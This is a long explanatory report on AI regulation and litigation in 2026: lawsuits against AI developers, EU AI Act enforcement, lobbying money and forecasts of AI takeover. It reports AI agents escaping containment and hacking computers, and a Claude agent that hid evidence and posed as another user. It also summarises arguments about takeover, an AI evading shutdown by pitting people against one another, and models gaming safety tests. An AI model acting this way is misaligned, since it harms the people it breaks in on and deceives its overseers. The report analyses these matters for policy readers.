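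These states also want to influence how OpenAI builds models. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November. The eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure such models are aligned with human values.

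California joined in mid-November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state had said OpenAI did not have to report this incident under SB 53, but Bonta could still sue under older, more general laws.

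### The suit to halt development

On 12 November, days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a much more ambitious suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The plaintiffs want the court to forbid the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. The companies could presumably keep selling their existing models.

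No statute forbids building a more capable model, so the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. It lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair, and a practice counts as unlawful if it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- having AI systems recursively improve themselves
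- trying to build AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The groups' case is much stronger on hacking than on the companies' other practices, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the companies have admitted to incidents. A court may still ask whether a company broke the law if it did not intend the break-in. For the other practices, the groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. Governments have used the same argument against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

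### Who may bring it

California voters restricted private suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, after lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses. Private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, so a general fear of human extinction from AI is not enough to sue under the law.

The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms these models could cause (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They have a good precedent in a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, which let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission. But money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count, and the groups will have to connect their spending to each defendant.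 An organisation that exists to campaign about AI may also struggle to show that this work took resources away from its other activities.

### The executives' own warnings

Courts often exclude second-hand statements, but a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own words against it. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) therefore quotes several of the companies' leaders in its introduction. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction".

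Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI can say that he was not speaking for it. Anthropic's statement is harder to dismiss. Two days before the lawsuit, the company warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The companies can reply that their executives' warnings are forecasts, not admissions that they are breaking the law today. Several of the same executives say they build AI partly to make it safer than it would otherwise be. Using the warnings in court also carries some risk, because executives may stop giving them. Securities law would still require listed companies to tell investors about serious risks, but the public would probably hear less from a private company such as OpenAI.

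### Obstacles to a freeze

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it, so formal replies were not due before mid-December.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September, before this suit, that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. The groups can cite past incidents, but these caused limited damage. They might justify an order to disconnect test environments from the internet. An order stopping five companies from building any better model, even one with no hacking ability, would be much harder to justify. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the case for that order is considerably weaker.

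A judge may also think that a court shouldn't decide the question. California courts can decline a case under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and the legislature has already chosen, in SB 53, to regulate developers through disclosure. The groups can answer that SB 53 doesn't permit anyone to create a nuisance.

An order would also be hard to apply. The judge would have to decide whether each update made a model "more capable" without an agreed measure or technical staff. The order would bind only the defendants, so Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers could carry on.

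Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit making the opposite accusation, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so a company that wants to slow down may be safer under a court order than under a private deal with its competitors.

### What each kind of case can change

| | Copyright | Death and injury | Halting development |
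| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the plaintiff must show | Copying that fair use does not excuse | A defect or carelessness that caused the harm | A lost resource and an unlawful or unfair practice |
| Likely result if the plaintiff wins | Payment or a licence | Damages, and pressure to redesign | A court order, possibly narrower than the one requested |
| What it mainly changes | The price of training data | How a product treats its users | Whether and how a company builds a model |
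| Progress | A $1.5 billion settlement; other cases continue | 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, and others elsewhere | Filed November 2026 |

The plaintiffs who have got furthest are asking for the least control over the technology. Copyright owners can identify the works at issue and seek damages set by statute. Families have suffered real injuries but have to prove what caused them. The nonprofits are mostly trying to prevent future injuries.

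Damages, like the liability proposed in the SAFE AI Act, also work poorly for the largest risks. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it from a disaster costing $10 trillion no more than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. This is the best argument for a court order before the harm occurs, even if the order the nonprofits want is too broad.

### Slow, uneven and open to outsiders

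Courts move much more slowly than AI companies. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the San Francisco court coordinated the first cases about it. In December the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT was a product. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, as Anthropic's Jack Clark has said it might, a trial on the nonprofits' claims could easily come too late.

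The results are also uneven. Nine state courts could each rule differently on the attorneys general's claims, and the strictest ruling could in practice set the rule for everyone, much as the strictest state law can. Payment depends partly on luck and paperwork. Authors whose publishers didn't register the copyright in time got no share of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

Supporters of these lawsuits reply, with slight exaggeration, that outsiders have no other recourse. Anyone can vote or lobby, but no legislator has to answer them. The public can't sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties, OpenAI's agreement with Bonta, SB 53 or the White House accord. A grieving family whose lawyer will work for a share of the award can at least make OpenAI respond to the family's accusations and, if the case goes far enough, produce its records.

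## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI models themselves, whereas families and advocacy groups that sue AI companies in America mostly rely on laws older than ChatGPT. The Act also applies to American developers that sell in Europe, and it lets officials demand documents, test a model and have it taken off the market. Officials have had these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December the European Commission, the EU's executive, had sent many questions but announced no fines, and it was deciding whether to open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

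### The duties and the compute threshold

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. Article 51 defines a narrower class of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the Act has no revenue test. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows a model will meet the threshold, and lets it argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

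| Article | Who it covers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53 | All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a policy for obeying EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training data |
| 54 | Developers outside the EU | Appoint a representative in the EU |
| 55 | Models with systemic risk | Test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from cyberattacks |

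Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. The risks covered by Article 55 include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The duties began in August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Compliance was uneven in the first months. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers described their training data only in broad terms, while the open-source company Hugging Face published detailed templates.

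### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to test their models but does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. It is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code of practice from September 2024, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and advocacy groups could comment. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for models with systemic risk.

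A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, report to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on each new model before selling it in Europe, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. Anthropic dropped a similar promise to pause from its own policy in February 2026, but it signed the Code and so has kept a version of that promise in Europe.

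The Code also calls for outside evaluators. A developer can forgo them if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the process, or if the developer searched and found nobody qualified. Developers must file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

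Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories to the Code. Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

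Kaplan had a point about scope, since Article 55 does not expressly require outside evaluators. But Meta still has to comply with the Act, and because it didn't sign the Code, it has to persuade officials that its own methods are good enough. Meta may also have refused to sign because it can't easily monitor or withdraw the models it gives away.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions overreach. Signatories to the copyright chapter promise to respect websites' machine-readable instructions not to copy them and to avoid well-known piracy sites. Authors have since sued xAI over pirated books, so its objection to that chapter was not only about principle.

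The companies that signed the Code have met as a task force since January 2026. The Code has become harder for developers to ignore now that the AI Office can enforce the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

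### The companies' demands

Developers began lobbying before the Act passed. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, according to documents that Time later published. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models, a position that suited Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise applied the strictest ones only to the largest models.

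The companies then objected to the Code, mostly to its copyright measures and to outside testing. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" in February 2025, and Meta said it would not sign the draft as it stood. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters while other participants had far less access. Some of this extra access was reasonable, since the developers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures, but they also had the most to gain from a weaker text.

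The third draft of the code of practice, published in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every signatory must assess to a list of further risks to consider. The final version kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exceptions. We can't infer that the companies' requests led to either change, because governments and academics also commented on the drafts.

The US government took the companies' side. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

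In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's spokesman said there would be no pause. Mistral signed the Code despite having asked for the pause.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission's position softened within months. In September, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, still opposed delaying the Act, but the Commission was already considering a "stop the clock" mechanism (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*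 (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Old start | New start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
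| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponements mostly help companies that use AI in sensitive decisions or build it into machines. The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards for these uses were not ready. That reason did not apply to general-purpose models, which had the Code instead, and most of the big developers had already signed it. Anthropic had also announced Mythos a month before the deal, which made it a bad time to propose loosening the rules on hacking risk.

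The Omnibus also concentrated supervision in Brussels. The AI Office now oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so OpenAI should mostly deal with one regulator over ChatGPT instead of one in each member state. That is simpler for the company, but it also puts ChatGPT under the officials who know most about OpenAI's models.

### The AI Office's powers and the largest fine

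The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may turn to its formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Article 91 lets the office demand information and documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wants. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

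Article 101 caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined without breaking any safety rule, for example for giving misleading answers or denying officials access to its model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

If a developer had worldwide revenue of €20 billion in 2026 and the Commission fined it in 2027, the fine could be up to €600 million, or 3% of that revenue. For a startup with revenue of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. The 3% limit applies when revenue is above €500 million, because it is then higher than €15 million.

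According to the law firm Freshfields, the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole group. Google could therefore owe 3% of Alphabet's revenue, or about $12 billion on its 2025 figures, even though most of that money came from advertising. The American state laws cap fines at $3 million per violation. Actual EU fines would probably be much lower than the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

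### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The summer's hacking incidents gave the AI Office its first cases. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, officials said they were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. California's law had not required such a report.

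The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that officials could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

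OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily handed over some documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Some of the questions came from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

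Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

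### Whether the Act covers a failed test

The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin's sources that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to escape.

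The Commission's best answer may be that a developer's duties last as long as its model is on sale. If a version of the escaped model was already available in Europe, poor containment could breach the developer's duty under Article 55 to manage that model's risks. The case would be much weaker for a model the company had never released. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

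Timing is another problem, because OpenAI's break-in happened in July, before Article 101 applied, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case against weak practices that continued after 2 August, or against a false answer to one of its questions.

The office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Research groups and two members of the European Parliament complained in a November open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Outsiders can help a little through two channels the office has opened, a confidential one for whistleblowers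 and another for companies that build on the models.

### Why Americans may get the European version

The law professor Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices the "Brussels effect". It occurs when a company wants European customers and finds it cheaper to make one product than two. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so the model that Americans use tends to reflect Europe's requirements for training. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory text at its start, the copyright duty applies wherever the training takes place. Developers also need to run a safety test only once, and when they fix a flaw for Europe, they normally fix it for everyone.

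Rules that affect only the sale of a model are easier to confine to Europe. Suppose the earlier developer, with revenue of €20 billion, makes a quarter of that in profit, does a fifth of its business in the EU, and depends entirely on a new model. If European paperwork takes three months, delaying the launch everywhere would cost €1.25 billion, while delaying it only in Europe would cost €250 million. The developer would probably make Europeans wait.

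The company would withhold the model from Europe permanently only if complying cost more than the roughly €1 billion a year in profit it earns there, or if it couldn't tell what officials would accept. The maximum fine of €600 million is about seven months of that profit, so the risk of a single fine would not be enough to keep the model out. A small developer with few European customers might leave much sooner.

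Companies have withheld models before. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulators were too unpredictable. The dispute was mostly about how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data. Withholding the models was easier for Meta partly because it gave them away, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would lose paying customers.

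Withholding a model also protects Europeans less than it seems to. The Act largely does not cover a model that a developer keeps in California for its own research, but that model could still break into a computer in Paris. Virkkunen has warned that such incidents often cross borders and will probably happen again. The EU is therefore seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that Trump's losses in the midterms have made one easier to reach.

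## What the participants think is at stake

People on all sides of these disputes believe the stakes are high. Some expect to make or lose billions of dollars. Others fear that AI will escape human control, that a few companies or governments will become too powerful, or that heavy rules will let China take the lead and delay medical advances. Most of them benefit if the public believes them, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't make the claims false.

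### Money

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, AP reported, and Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion in November. A rule that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost its owners about $8.5 billion, so political spending can pay off even if it rarely works.

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. That is about 0.015% of OpenAI's $852 billion value. If spending all the money had only raised OpenAI's value by that percentage, OpenAI's owners would have gained as much as the donors gave.

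A donation can only raise the chance of a law the donor wants, so the calculation should include the odds. If a federal law that overrode state AI laws would add 1.5%, or $12.8 billion, to OpenAI's value, the $125 million would pay for itself by making that law one percentage point more likely. Nobody could detect an effect that small. The valuation OpenAI was seeking from investors fell by at least $150 billion between September and December 2026, which is 1,200 times what the network said it had raised.

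But most of the people who would gain did not donate. The table shows how much each of OpenAI's owners would gain from a 1% rise in its value, based on shareholdings in October 2025.

| Owner | Gain from a 1% rise | Known gifts to Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $2.3 billion | Not among the main known donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $2.2 billion | Not among the main known donors |
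| Greg Brockman | $0.3 billion | $25 million, with his wife |
| Other employees and investors | $3.7 billion | $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm holds an unknown part of this |

Brockman's stake of about $30 billion is roughly 3.5% of OpenAI. He and his wife would recover their $25 million if the company's value rose by about $710 million, or only 0.08%. If one person owned all of OpenAI, a rise of 0.015% would repay the whole $125 million. An employee with $1 million of stock would gain only $800 from a 0.08% rise, and so has little financial reason to donate. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in many AI companies, so OpenAI's value is only part of their interest. Google and Meta would also benefit from lighter rules that other people had paid for.

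The same calculation applies to supporters of regulation. Anthropic's $40 million donation to Public First Action is about 0.003% of its valuation, and the company could easily recover it if new rules slowed its rivals or made customers trust its products more. This doesn't show why anyone gave. Brockman may sincerely think light rules are best for the world, and Anthropic may sincerely disagree. The calculation shows only that both can afford to act on their views without having to choose between those views and their wealth.

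### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. At OpenAI he led alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later headed safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

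On a podcast a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if the companies took no proactive steps.

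His argument has roughly three parts:

- Training rewards a model for getting a high score, and a model can get one without wanting what its developers want. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports his example of a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on a public site, hid the evidence from the person who maintained the software, and posed as another user to argue that its request was reasonable.
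- If AI takes over AI research, models may improve faster than people can learn to control them. By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
- Developers could not easily slow down at that point, because their security is weak. Someone could steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on.

Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

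Christiano also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. The committee's published powers do not clearly cover the pace of research, so he could vote to block a product but might have no formal way to stop the work that worries him most. His position makes the warning somewhat more credible, since a pause would probably cost OpenAI a lot of money. But his probabilities are personal judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

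He also worries that an AI system could exploit the struggle between companies and governments. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that a system trying to avoid a shutdown could play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to switch it off, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a company was to blame. Outsiders still can't tell who was to blame for the Fable 5 shutdown, even though no AI was trying to confuse them.

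### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. On 10 November 2026 it published Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

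Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8). METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.4 times for AI alone.

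The forecasters then tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgement gave a date in 2027, while extending developers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027, or somewhat later once they added an estimate of how slowly AI was speeding things up in May. The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, since several use the same METR estimate or assume that a recent trend will continue.

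The forecasters' mixed record and shifting dates are further reasons for caution. Even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026, and the forecasters could not settle on why it was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a government can't treat dates that move this much as a schedule.

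Outsiders can't check the most important number either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Christiano cited METR's work as one reason for his alarm, so his warning and the forecast both rest partly on the same redacted evidence.

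### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked.

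The review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

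METR's conclusion is compatible with Christiano's warning because METR judged the models of July 2026, while Christiano was predicting what companies might build by late 2027. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that safety will disappear as they improve. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a more capable model would try to escape human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the tests.

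| Source | Claim | Period | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | About a 10% risk of an AI takeover | The year to November 2027 | A personal judgement |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence | The same year, if nobody slows down | A personal judgement |
| AI Futures Project | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers is likely | By the end of 2027, if nobody slows down | Relies heavily on one uncertain estimate |
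| METR | Low risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models | Models as of July 2026 | The reason may not hold for later models |

This evidence makes it reasonable for a government to plan for loss of control, especially after the summer's incidents showed that models can enter real companies' systems without anyone intending it. It still falls well short of showing that a takeover is likely. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November also treat the executives' own warnings as evidence.

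Some critics think these warnings distract from more ordinary dangers. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who discloses that he represents copyright owners in eight cases against AI companies, argues in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios don't lead to realistic policies. He expects a catastrophe to come from badly aligned AI, not from an AI with evil intentions. His disagreement with Christiano is smaller than it sounds, because Christiano's scenario doesn't require evil intentions either, and both men worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal effectively.

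### Concentrated power

A second fear is that AI will remain under human control, but that very few people will have that control. This fear predates the current models. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite.

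The founders' voting control at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic supports this worry. If AI could replace most of their employees, these founders would also escape an important check on their power, because they could ignore a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

Amodei accepts part of the criticism. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its weaker safety policy and its leaked bill. Amodei replied in October that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He conceded some mistakes but said that over the past year Anthropic had done more that was costly and good for safety, such as supporting SB 53, filtering out help with biological weapons and clashing with the Pentagon. He also pointed out that a critic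 could find an ulterior motive behind each of these decisions.

He is right that sacrifices deserve more weight than words. But he also says that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to push other developers towards safer behaviour. On this view, almost anything that helps the company grow can count as helping safety, so outsiders can learn little about its motives from its growth alone. They can learn more from its decisions to delay or limit a profitable product.

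Governments could abuse capable AI too, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance. A government that controlled the most capable models could watch or coerce people without the cooperation of many officials. People who want to stop companies from becoming too powerful therefore often disagree about how much power to give officials.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

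In November 2026, several AI leaders debated whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

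Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Wang and Altman had a commercial reason to join in, since Anthropic is a competitor that had listed on the stock market six days before the report. Their companies also sell AI that makes decisions for people. This doesn't make them wrong about human control, but neither statement settles which humans should have it. If Meta keeps humans in charge of its AI, Zuckerberg will have the most control over it.

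Amodei's distinction makes sense for a car but becomes harder to apply as tasks accumulate. If a welfare agency asks an AI to check one disability claim, that is a task, and an official can review it. If the agency later lets the AI decide two million claims a year and officials review one in a thousand, the AI decides 1,998,000 claims without a human check. It then largely determines how the law works in practice, though nobody voted to let it govern. The agency would need rules about how many decisions people must review and who answers for mistakes, because rules about a model's release would not address this problem.

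### China, jobs and the benefits of AI

Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Many opponents of strict rules share his premise. They argue that if China gets the most capable AI first, American safety laws will have achieved little, because a government with fewer scruples will set the terms. Companies that want lighter rules gain from this argument, but the competition between the two countries is real.

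Competition with China can also support stricter rules. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Christiano makes a similar point. If they are right, a law that forced companies to improve their security would help the United States keep its lead, even if it delayed new models by several months. The rivalry is therefore a stronger argument against a rule that stops only American companies than against one that requires them to improve their security.

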